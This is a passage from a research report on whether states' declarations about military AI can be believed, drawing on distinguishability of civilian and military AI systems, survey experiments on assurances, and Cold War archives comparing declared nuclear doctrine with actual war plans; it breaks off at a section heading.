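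The system around a model includes its software, data connections and any hardware it controls. A developer can make more specific claims about this system, for example that it answers customers' questions or steers a survey drone. Hickey rates the ease of telling civilian from military use as medium for software and high for hardware, because physical equipment has limits that outsiders can see. In 2009, for instance, Vladimir Putin welcomed an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defence system, which would have done little against Russian missiles. But civilian and military hardware can become harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe score drones as easy to distinguish until 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial licence. After that, many civilian drones came to look and fly like military ones.

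At deployment, the claim is that only civilians use the system, or that the armed forces use a different one. Outsiders can read usage policies and sometimes contracts. Hickey proposes comparing civilian progress with the military progress that follows from it. If a 10% civilian improvement brings a 9% military one, Hickey would call distinguishability low. But this ratio measures how much a rival should worry about civilian progress, not how easily it can tell civilian use from military use, since an army could benefit enormously from civilian AI while using it in plain view. In 2024 Hickey also judged military integration "very limited", which is out of date now that leading developers hold military contracts.

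### When an army adopts a retailer's model

Suppose a retailer plans its deliveries with a model that its developer describes as a tool for commercial logistics. The country's army then adopts the same model to supply its brigades. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that would suit the army, in which the commercial model remains in use but state-owned software governs how it is used and authorises action.

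| Stage | At the retailer | In the army | What a foreign analyst could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sales, stock and lorry routes | Fuel, ammunition and unit locations | Almost nothing, since the data are secret and fine-tuning takes little computing power |
| Capabilities | Plans deliveries as demand changes | Largely the same | Similar test results before and after |
| System | Connects to warehouse software | Connects to military supply records, with new approval rules | Tenders, contractors' job advertisements, perhaps new servers at bases |
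| Deployment | Warehouse staff use it every day | Supply officers train on it and try it in an exercise | Training courses, exercises, changes in convoy patterns |

The declaration that the model is for commercial logistics describes the first two rows, where an outsider would notice hardly any change. The useful signs come from converting the model to military use. Hickey lists military research, extra testing and making the model compatible with existing defence systems among the costs of conversion. An army could skip much of this work and leave fewer traces, but it would then be relying on an untested system to supply its ammunition.

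These signs are much better at exposing military use than at confirming civilian use. A tender for ammunition-planning software is strong evidence that the army wants the model, but the lack of a tender means little unless the government normally publishes them. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that the army has adopted the model. If 60% of such adoptions leave visible signs, finding none lowers the estimate to 29%. In a secretive state where only 10% leave signs, it falls only to 47%. A declaration of civilian use is therefore more believable from a government that is open about its military purchases.

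Intelligence services may detect some conversions to military use on their own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may often be confident they can locate each other's important military facilities, in which case they would not need to check civilian computing. It also notes that some dangerous uses may not need an easily found facility. Logistics software running on ordinary servers would be especially hard to locate.

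*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI for national security is separating from the public kind, with its own clearances and infrastructure. This separation would make civilian systems easier to identify but declarations about them less useful, because the military systems that worry a rival most would be developed elsewhere.

Even if the analyst proves that the army has adopted the model, this doesn't show what the army intends to do, because better supply planning helps with both defence and invasion.

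### How far the comparison applies to AI

The evidence for the dead zone is only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe's sorting of cases is open to question. They score chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identically, as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, rare in armed forces and common in civilian industry. Yet they put chemical weapons with the technologies for which inspections can work, and biological weapons in the dead zone. Their sorting matches what happened, since the chemical weapons treaty has an inspection system and the biological one does not, but the scores alone could not have predicted that difference.

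It is also unclear whether foundation models belong in this comparison. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, production tools and technologies that merely improve weapons, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They had good reason to, because states have hardly tried to limit these technologies, and counting them as failures would have made the theory look stronger than the evidence justified. But AI resembles the excluded technologies at least as much as it resembles a warship. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank, similarly calls AI a general-purpose enabling capability rather than a class of weapons.

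Cyber weapons are probably the closest case to AI in the data set. An attacker and a bank's security team can use the same network scanner to find weaknesses, and no agreement forbids states from developing such tools. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had intrusive access to German factories, but they struggled to tell general machinery from arms machinery, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. If AI is similar, even a thorough inspection might not prove civilian use.

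Hickey's ratings are one person's judgements and are not based on a comparable set of cases. Some of the proposals would also serve an AI company's interests. Hickey prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models, and says proprietary models have safeguards that discourage military use, though these reassure a rival only if the company refuses its own government as a customer. But Hickey's main conclusion is awkward for OpenAI, because it implies that more general commercial models will look more threatening to other countries.

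Most of this evidence concerns treaties that limit weapons. A declaration can succeed more easily, because it only has to change a rival's estimate and can describe what a state does with a technology rather than what it possesses. Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behaviour when a technology falls into the dead zone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where other states would notice it. A government could similarly promise to keep its autonomous vessels out of a particular strait. Its rival could check that promise without inspecting software, but might discover a breach only once the vessels had arrived.

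## Experiments and archives on who believes a stated intention

A navy that promises to keep its autonomous vessels out of a strait wants its rival to believe the promise before it has been tested. Formal theory sets out when the rival should believe it. To find out when people actually do, political scientists have run experiments that present volunteers with invented crises and change one detail at a time. They have also read what past leaders and intelligence services wrote while deciding whom to trust.

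No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a state's pledge about AI. Patell and Guest write most directly about such pledges, but they argue from a model. The experimental evidence comes from disputes over islands, armies and foreign aid.

### What a record of restraint is worth

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) ask why weaker states so often defy the United States, whose threats are highly credible. They argue that a state gives in only if it believes that doing so will end the matter. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, dismantled Libya's nuclear programme after assurances that Washington would not press for regime change, but the United States intervened against him in 2011.

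In March 2018 they gave a scenario to a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults. In the scenario, China demands in 2025 that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. The Chinese leader threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses, but says he looks forward to peaceful relations. Every respondent read that assurance. Half were told that China had military superiority in the region, and half that the United States did. Separately, half were told that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another island chain, and half that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

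China's record affected the credibility of its assurance more than the military balance did. On a scale from 0 to 4, the assurance's average credibility was 1.72 with the bad record and 2.06 with the good one, while Chinese military superiority lowered it by 0.18. Superiority also made China's threat more credible, by 0.40, and on balance it made respondents less willing to resist. The good record had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, so a state can apparently gain a reputation for restraint without looking weak. The good record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

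These shifts are modest compared with the spread of individual answers, which had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Even when China was described as having kept its word, the average answer only reached the middle of the scale, where respondents thought further pressure was about as likely as not. The effect of power is also a problem for a state that leads in AI, because its lead gives other states a reason to want reassurance but makes that reassurance harder to believe.

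Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, pointed out that when China broke its word in this design, it had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying. He therefore ran an experiment that held the aggressive act constant, and registered his hypotheses and main measures in advance. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could count as a breach of an earlier commitment, China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

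News of the breach lowered China's rating by 0.40 and cut the share of respondents inclined to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share inclined to believe Japan fell by 5 points, just short of statistical significance. Americans penalised a rival at least twice as heavily as an ally for the same breach. This should help rivals reassure each other, because promises between rivals most need a penalty for breaking them.

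But losing credibility may do a government little further harm. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the country's change of policy, would work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did no worse than Japan. A government that loses credibility but keeps its partners has less to fear from breaking its word. Takei measured the damage after a breach, so the results don't show whether the prospect of damage makes a promise more believable.

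Takei's respondents had the breach pointed out to them, too, whereas outsiders may never discover that a government has broken an AI pledge.

### Words with and without matching conduct

Both of those experiments varied a state's record. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, varied a state's words and conduct separately, so theirs is the closest test of declarations themselves. Their participants were 813 staff of American foreign-policy think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was not a democracy, had grown quickly and would probably be much more powerful in 25 years. Its foreign aid either followed international good practice or mainly benefited local elites. Its leaders' speeches expressed either satisfaction or dissatisfaction with how the major international economic institutions were run.

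Conduct had a larger effect than speeches. Among the professionals, 56% called the country a threat to American security when its aid broke the norms and 30% when its aid followed them. Among the public, the figures were 43% and 26%. Reassuring speeches lowered the professionals' figure by only about 7 percentage points on average, but that average combines very different results. The table gives the share of professionals who saw a threat; its first row is calculated from the averages and differences that Powers and Strange report.

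| Aid programme | Speeches express satisfaction | Speeches express dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Follows international norms | About 22% | About 37% |
| Breaks international norms | 57% | 56% |

Speeches had no effect when conduct contradicted them, and lowered the figure by a further 14.9 points when conduct matched. Among the public, the figure also fell by 14.9 points with good conduct and by less than 4 with bad conduct, although the smaller sample makes that contrast less certain. Statements of good intentions seem to help once other evidence has made those intentions plausible.

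The speeches changed opinions about the country more than opinions about how to treat it. Good conduct raised the professionals' support for giving the country more influence in international economic institutions by 24 points, while reassuring speeches raised it by about 2, which could be due to chance. Powers and Strange suggest, reasonably, that a country that says it is satisfied doesn't seem to need more influence.

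The larger difficulty in applying this to AI is that every respondent knew how the country behaved. A foreign analyst reading an AI declaration often has almost no conduct to compare it with, and Powers and Strange did not test that situation.

Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested reassurance in the laboratory, with players who had to act on their beliefs. They used Andrew Kydd's model, in which a cooperative gesture is most informative when the stakes are high enough to deter hostile players from making it, but not benign ones.

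Players' behavior changed in the direction the model predicts, but the effects were far smaller. Even under the best conditions, a cooperative gesture left considerable uncertainty, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Kydd had also argued that benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with, but in the laboratory low initial trust substantially reduced cooperation. This makes declarations less promising between governments that already suspect each other, since a declaration is usually a weaker signal than the gestures in the game.

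Conciliatory gestures may fail to reassure partly because people give bad news more weight than good news. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that a representative sample of Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias. Some of it may be reasonable, because troops can return to a border quickly and misplaced trust may do more harm than misplaced suspicion.

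Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) show in *The Price of Peace* that people embrace information that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. They question whether a signal has a fixed meaning, whereas models usually treat its cost as a property of the signal itself. If the same is true of AI disclosure, a published safety framework would mostly reassure foreigners who already thought well of the country that published it.

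### Would voters punish a broken AI pledge?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voters punish a leader who breaks a promise not to fight. According to Takei, Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the experiment in a study published in 2023 but could not reproduce the result.

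The only evidence on AI is indirect and concerns which promises voters might care to defend. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a survey of 9,000 people that the polling firm Ipsos conducted in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country. A promise to keep humans in control of lethal force would therefore probably be the most embarrassing for a government to break.

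Even there, opposition was mild. Britain was the only country where the average rating of the autonomous system fell below the midpoint, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Public opinion would give less backing to promises about intelligence analysis or recommending targets. Jungherr and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectation, that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some of these people may expect other states to build it anyway. A government that broke its pledge could appeal to that fear.

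Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about broken promises, and voters may resent a lie about something they would have accepted if asked. Still, the study's results give a rival little reason to count on foreign voters to enforce most AI declarations.

### How leaders and intelligence services judged three adversaries

Surveys seldom include the people who decide whether to trust a rival. To find out what evidence such people used, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials for *In the Eye of the Beholder*. Her three cases were Britain facing Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration facing the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988.

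She compared three explanations. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from the size and growth of an adversary's forces. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at costly acts, such as invading or withdrawing from a country, or signing a binding treaty. Under her own selective attention thesis, what observers notice depends on who they are. Leaders favour vivid, personal information and whatever fits their existing theories, while intelligence services favour what they are practised at measuring, usually military hardware.

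Neville Chamberlain is a clear example of a leader relying on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the Cabinet much the same, though some ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up this view only in March 1939, when Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, breaking an assurance Hitler had given him personally.

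Reagan also trusted the impressions he formed over four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev. He was struck that people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union. In September 1987, his secretary of state, George Shultz, accepted the Soviet foreign minister's private assurance that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. But acts that required sacrifice also mattered to both men. The start of the withdrawal in 1988 and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections persuaded them that Soviet intentions had changed.

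The same acts did not sway the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, at all. Carter's administration had been just as divided over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, even though an invasion is about as costly as a signal can be. Carter took the invasion as proof that the Soviet Union was expansionist, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they reached in Vienna six months earlier. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, thought the motive was mainly defensive.

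Intelligence services worked differently. In their estimates, American analysts inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet forces, and they treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical throughout 1987 and 1988. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those projections. British military intelligence also reasoned from German rearmament, although the evidence for the British case is weaker because political intelligence was mainly the Foreign Office's job.

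Yarhi-Milo predicts that leaders will neglect a rival's weapons counts and "the contents of its doctrinal manuals" because such evidence, however reliable, is abstract and dull. She did not test this separately by tracing how a government used a particular manual, but no leader in her three cases changed his mind because of one. A written AI doctrine or safety framework seems badly suited to both leaders and intelligence services. It is too dry for a president, and it gives an intelligence service nothing to count, so the service would more likely count chips and data centres.

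Public statements did alarm Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office. By mid-1934 he had concluded from Hitler's writings, a steady stream of German speeches and broadcasts, and German conduct that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. He urged colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". Vansittart was already suspicious, so his case also fits the pattern of people finding what they expect. But it is reasonable to take menacing statements more seriously than soothing ones, because a peaceful state usually has little to gain by sounding as if it plans a conquest.

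### Comparing the experiments with the archives

Random assignment lets an experimenter isolate a cause. Takei could separate the effect of a broken promise from that of a military buildup because some respondents read about both and others only about the buildup. Nobody can separate the causes this way for Reagan, who came to like Gorbachev in the same years that Gorbachev made large concessions. Reagan's own account of why he changed his mind may also be wrong. But the archives record people with a great deal at stake choosing what to pay attention to, a choice that an experimenter makes for the respondents.

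Experiments and archives both show that prior beliefs shape how people read a signal. This was true of the survey subjects of Kertzer and colleagues, and of Weinberger and Vance over several years. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that reassuring words work best alongside reassuring acts. The professionals in Powers and Strange's sample responded to speeches only when the country's conduct matched, and Reagan's warmth towards Gorbachev became a settled judgement as Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan.

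The experimental and archival findings differ on how much military power matters. Chinese superiority made the assurance less credible to Cebul and colleagues' respondents, but the leaders in the archives rarely cited arms when they judged intentions. The experiment's design may explain the difference, because respondents had just read an expert's assessment of the military balance, while a president had many other things to think about. Intelligence analysts, who studied the military balance for a living, reasoned more like the respondents.

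The findings are harder to reconcile when a country's conduct contradicts its words. In Powers and Strange's experiment, speeches did not help a country that behaved badly. Yet Chamberlain trusted Hitler's assurances after Germany had remilitarised the Rhineland and annexed Austria. Meeting in person may explain the difference, since a written scenario cannot reproduce hours of conversation with the man making the promise. If so, leaders would be more persuasive explaining an AI policy face to face than in any document, whether or not they were honest. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whether observers judged correctly, but Chamberlain's case shows that a persuasive meeting can mislead.

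The gap between the public and professionals looks less serious. In Powers and Strange's study, both groups moved in the same direction, but conduct had a larger effect on professionals (27 points) than on the public (17 points). Surveys of the public may therefore show the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. However, the professionals were think-tank staff rather than presidents, and they risked nothing by answering.

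The narrow range of nationalities studied is a bigger limitation. Cebul and colleagues, Takei, and Powers and Strange all questioned people in the United States, and every leader and intelligence service in Yarhi-Milo's cases was American or British. She explains that non-democracies have not released enough records for comparable work. Her cases and these experiments therefore offer almost no direct evidence of how officials in Beijing or Moscow would interpret an American declaration about AI.

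## Cold War archives: declared doctrine against actual plans

In 1956 Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the word "policy" has two senses. Declaratory policy is what a government says it would do with its forces, worded for its effect on an audience. Action policy is the set of guidelines that would actually govern those forces in a crisis. Nitze had in mind the Eisenhower administration's threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which he doubted Washington would carry out in most conflicts.

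A rival usually knows a state's declared doctrine but has to guess at its actual plans. Cold War historians can sometimes compare the two, because East Germany's military files became accessible after German reunification in 1990 and the United States has declassified parts of its early nuclear war plans.

### The Soviet pledge on first use

In June 1982, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the United Nations that his country "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons". Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* quoted the promise but also asked whether Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. The pledge was awkward for NATO, whose strategy allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war.

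The dates of the secret Warsaw Pact papers collected in *A Cardboard Castle?*, edited by Mastny and Byrne (2005), don't support the conclusion that the pledge was a lie, though the headline of a press release about the collection gives that impression (National Security Archive, *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show*, 2005). The collection includes the papers from 1977, 1978 and 1989 listed below. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes the 1964 plan. In *Kämpfen können, um nicht kämpfen zu müssen*, Lautsch (2021) recalls the planning of 1983 and 1985, in which he took part as head of operations in an East German military district.

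| Date | Evidence | What it shows | Could it prove a breach of the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Soviet General Staff war plan, found in Prague | An offensive reaching the Lyon area within nine days, after an initial NATO strike | No, it is 18 years too early |
| 1977 and 1978 | Marshal Ogarkov's analysis of the Zapad exercise; a Soviet statement to the Pact's chiefs of staff | Using nuclear weapons first to forestall NATO | No, both are at least four years too early |
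| 1983 and 1985 | Operational planning for East Germany's 5th Army | Nuclear targets chosen by the Soviet army | No, a target list doesn't show who would fire first |
| May 1989 | Report on Vltava-89, an exercise in Czechoslovakia | Officers practising a nuclear battle against forces that had broken through | No, for the same reason |

Lautsch says the Soviet target list troubled him greatly at the time. He also knew that NATO planned to use nuclear weapons on a comparable scale. An army needs such a list for retaliation as much as for a first strike.

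Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union adjusted its exercises to fit the pledge. A survey by the German parliament's research staff, *Erkenntnisse zu den während des Kalten Krieges von der Sowjetunion* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), reports that in Pact exercises after 1981 the Pact no longer used its own nuclear weapons when attacking westwards, but its source for this is a 1994 news magazine article. Heuser's *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (1993), which draws on Pact and East German archives, found that until the mid-1980s the exercises always envisaged an offensive that would reach the Channel within a few days. Such an offensive was alarming, but if fought with conventional weapons it would not have broken a promise about nuclear ones.

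The pledge may have had an unstated exception for preemption, meaning a strike on an enemy who seems about to launch one. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a study for which a Pentagon contractor interviewed Soviet generals, analysts and weapons designers as the Cold War ended. The officers insisted that the Soviet Union had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s. According to the study, analysts who saw a first-strike policy in the East German files had confused it with preemption. In the exercises, the Pact struck after seeing NATO prepare to strike.

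Soviet planners cared about this distinction, but it would have been little comfort to NATO. If Moscow had misread a NATO precaution as preparation for a launch, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its word.

The former officials disagreed about whether preemption outlived the pledge. General Andriian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviet Union renounced it by 1980. The missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that the General Staff never really accepted having to wait for the first blow. According to *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015), Colonel General Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, said in 2005 that Soviet plans were to strike as soon as tensions rose, and that "Gromyko may have said one thing, but the military had other ideas". Andrei Gromyko, the foreign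 minister, had read out Brezhnev's pledge. Burlakov was speaking more than twenty years after the pledge, and his memory is weaker evidence than a dated order would be. Still, it seems likely that the political leaders did not want to fire first and that some of their officers went on thinking about preemption.

American intelligence gave the pledge little weight. In June 1986 the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence wrote a secret assessment, *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation*, based on Pact exercises and military writings. Its declassified text never mentions the pledge. The directorate found a "strong bias" in Soviet doctrine for massive preemption. It judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to forestall a large NATO strike or to avoid general defeat, and that Pact theorists took only the first reason seriously.

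The CIA was most worried about two moments in a war, when Pact troops reached NATO's defences along the Weser and when they reached the Rhine. Soviet planners expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons at those points, and they doubted that they could detect the preparations in time. The pressure to preempt would therefore have been greatest just as their conventional attack was succeeding. Even a Soviet leader who sincerely meant the 1982 no-first-use pledge might have abandoned it when his troops reached the Rhine.

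The pledge was also a poor guide to wider Soviet intentions. The CIA thought the Pact expected to win a conventional war in Europe. If so, the Soviet Union had good reason to keep the fighting non-nuclear whether it meant to defend itself or to invade. But Pact documents show that its members felt increasingly outmatched by Western technology from the late 1970s. To the extent that they believed this, the Soviet Union gave up more by making the pledge than the CIA supposed. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

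### Assured destruction and the American war plans

In the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, began telling the public that the United States deterred war through "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a large share of the Soviet Union's population and industry even after absorbing a Soviet attack. NATO adopted the strategy of flexible response in 1967. Its forces would first defend the border by conventional means, then escalate deliberately if they were about to be overrun, and launch a general nuclear attack only as a last resort. Someone who heard both declarations might have concluded that the United States would wait to be attacked and then escalate in measured steps.

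The actual instructions were in the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, aimed weapons at 1,043 points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. Its sixteen options varied with the amount of warning, from an immediate launch of the forces on alert to a launch of everything after 28 hours. Planners also sought an average 85% probability of delivering weapons to their targets, above the 75% minimum their superiors required, which increased the number of weapons the plan called for.

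SIOP-62 is older than both declarations, so the fair comparison is with its successor, SIOP-63, which shaped American planning until the mid-1970s. Burr and Savranskaya report that SIOP-63 allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, but one way to hit fewer targets was to use only the Strategic Air Command and the Polaris submarines, which together still had most of the country's long-range nuclear weapons. SIOP-63 also included a preemptive option, defined as launching on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack on the United States or its allies.

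McNamara's statement accurately described what American forces could do, and officials used it largely to decide how many weapons were enough. But it was misleading about what those forces would do, because it left out preemption. For flexible response, the gap between declared doctrine and actual plans is harder to measure. Much of that strategy concerned conventional troops and short-range weapons in Europe, which the SIOP histories hardly cover, so the histories provide evidence mainly about its last and largest step.

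American officials revealed some of this deliberately. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, talked publicly about limited nuclear strikes because he feared that Moscow no longer believed the United States would use its long-range weapons to defend Europe. In 1980 the main points of PD-59, a presidential directive on targeting, leaked. American officials wanted Soviet leaders to know that the plan threatened their hold on power. The figures for SIOP-62 and the definition of preemption in SIOP-63 became public much later, after the National Security Archive appealed for their release.

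Almost all the Soviet officers interviewed for the contractor's study said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was satellite photographs of American missile silos, which looked poorly protected and stood close to one another and to their control centre. Soviet analysts reasoned that such missiles could not survive an attack and must be meant for use before one. American plans did include striking first, but that option depended on warning of an attack, so the analysts inferred more aggression from the silos than the plans justified.

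Better access to the other side's secrets did not end this suspicion. Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* describes reports on NATO's military posture that East German spies supplied to their own leaders and ultimately to Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, Warsaw Pact spies had extensive access to secret Western planning documents that were plainly defensive, but Marxist-Leninist doctrine distorted how the Pact read them. The CIA likewise blamed Pact misperceptions less on a lack of information than on a habit of assuming that NATO made decisions as the Soviet Union did. Pact commanders also misled their own soldiers by telling them that NATO had four times as many tanks as the Pact, when the Pact had twice as many as NATO.

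This weakens the case that fuller disclosure of AI doctrine would settle a rival's fears. These officials had the actual plans, which is more than any declaration would offer, and many still saw preparations for aggression.

### A false declaration about biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, make or stockpile such weapons. Within two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian research institutes and factories that secretly expanded the country's weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

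The American government publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found it plausible. Western intelligence grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Before then, the Soviet government had filed annual returns under confidence-building measures that the treaty's members agreed on in 1986, but had left the weapons programme out of them.

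The no-first-use pledge concerned a decision that no Soviet leader ever had to make, so nobody can be sure whether the pledge was false. The biological declarations described existing laboratories, so the officials who signed them could have checked their accuracy that day, but outsiders could not because the convention had no inspectors.

### The defensive doctrine of 1987 and the withdrawals that followed

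On 29 May 1987 the Warsaw Pact announced that its doctrine would be "strictly defensive" and that it would keep only the weapons "sufficient" for defence. In *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, Stoecker (1988) noted that others had called this communiqué revolutionary, but suspected that officers in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany might lack enthusiasm for it.

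Nine days before the communiqué, Fritz Streletz, a senior East German general, sent the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a private report on the new doctrine. Streletz (1987) wrote in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* that the Pact would never start military action unless attacked, would never use nuclear weapons first and had no territorial claims on any country. Moscow was evidently not giving its allies a secret doctrine that contradicted the public one.

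The Pact's armies changed more slowly than its declared doctrine. Heuser found that defensive strategies entered Pact exercises only gradually, against strong East German opposition. East Germany probably objected partly because, if the Pact could no longer carry a war into West Germany, the fighting would take place in East Germany. In November 1987 the Pact's defence ministers discussed the doctrine's military consequences, and Kessler (1987), in *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker*, stressed the need to defend the Pact's territory right at the border between the two German states. Two years after the announcement, officers still had difficulty deciding when a defensive doctrine allowed them to counterattack, according to the report on Vltava-89 that Mastny and Byrne published.

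Accounts differ on how far the change went. Lautsch remembers a real shift in the late 1980s towards a defence that resembled NATO's. The National Security Archive holds that the offensive strategy was so ingrained in the Soviet system that the Soviets could not carry out a defensive one before the system collapsed. Both could be right, since staff officers can rewrite a plan much faster than an army can retrain and re-equip.

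In mid-1988, Soviet leaders were sincere about the declaration, but to an analyst in Bonn or Washington their forces still looked built for attack. Mikhail Gorbachev changed that on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. By 1991 it would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw units trained for assault landings and river crossings.

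The choice of units mattered as much as the number, because an army planning only to defend needs fewer tanks and less bridging equipment near the frontier. NATO could count the divisions by satellite, and foreign journalists watched the first tanks leave Hungary by rail in April 1989. To prepare an invasion after the withdrawal, the Soviet Union would first have had to bring the units back, and NATO would probably have noticed.

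Western analysts could therefore revise their estimates without deciding whether to trust Gorbachev. In September 1989 American intelligence concluded that it would have significantly more warning of a Pact attack than it had assumed five years earlier. Analysts who still regarded Gorbachev's diplomacy as tactical could accept this conclusion because it concerned what Soviet forces could do. The doctrine helped to explain the withdrawals, which might otherwise have looked like a way to save money or clear out old tanks. When the two alliances' officers met for their first doctrine seminar in January 1990, the Soviet side could point to forces it had already withdrawn by train.

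The conclusions we can draw from this success are limited. After the revolutions of late 1989, new governments in Prague and Budapest demanded that all Soviet troops leave, so later departures are weaker evidence of whether Moscow would have kept its promise unprompted. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before anyone could see how long the defensive doctrine would last.

A government could withdraw armed drones from a border as publicly as Gorbachev withdrew tanks, but it would struggle to show that it had kept no copy of their software.

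### Lies, drift and plans for the worst case

The biological weapons returns were deliberate deception, since senior officials knew about the programme and organised its concealment. Most of the other gaps between declarations and actual plans have less sinister explanations.

Bureaucratic drift occurs when leaders declare a policy but the organisations below them keep working from older assumptions. During an exercise in 1972, Soviet generals showed Brezhnev the results of a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. They then asked him to press a button for the retaliatory strike. Danilevich, who served on the General Staff until 1990, recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". By his account, political leaders took part in no further nuclear exercises during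 his time there and left the officers to write the scenarios themselves. The leaders kept the power to decide on war, but they may not have known in much detail what their armed forces were preparing to do.

When war plans drifted from declared doctrine, soldiers were not always more warlike than politicians. Soviet military modelling suggested that nuclear weapons would halt operations in Europe and contaminate the Warsaw Pact's own territory. The General Staff accepted that the weapons had little use on the battlefield, but the Kremlin still ordered it to plan for their use.

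Armies also prepare for situations that they hope to avoid. The 1964 plan began with a NATO attack, and the preemptive option in SIOP-63 depended on warning of a Soviet one. Neither shows that the planners wanted a war. In one case, secret planning was milder than declared doctrine. Moscow threatened an all-out response to any use of nuclear weapons, but from the late 1970s the General Staff studied smaller replies, such as answering twenty American strikes with fifteen or thirty of its own. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence matters for eighteen years in the Communist Party's Central Committee, later said that he did not know what the leadership would have done. If someone so close to the decision could not tell from the plans what the leadership intended, a foreign analyst with a stolen copy could hardly have done so.

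These gaps can look alike from outside. A rival who saw Warsaw Pact officers rehearse a nuclear battle in 1989 could have concluded that the defensive doctrine was a lie, that the officers had not caught up with it, or that they were practising their response to a NATO strike. Each explanation would have called for a different response. Inspections help if the doctrine is a lie, but if officers have not caught up with it, the rival might need to ask the other government to change its training and standing orders.

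### Which gaps historians find

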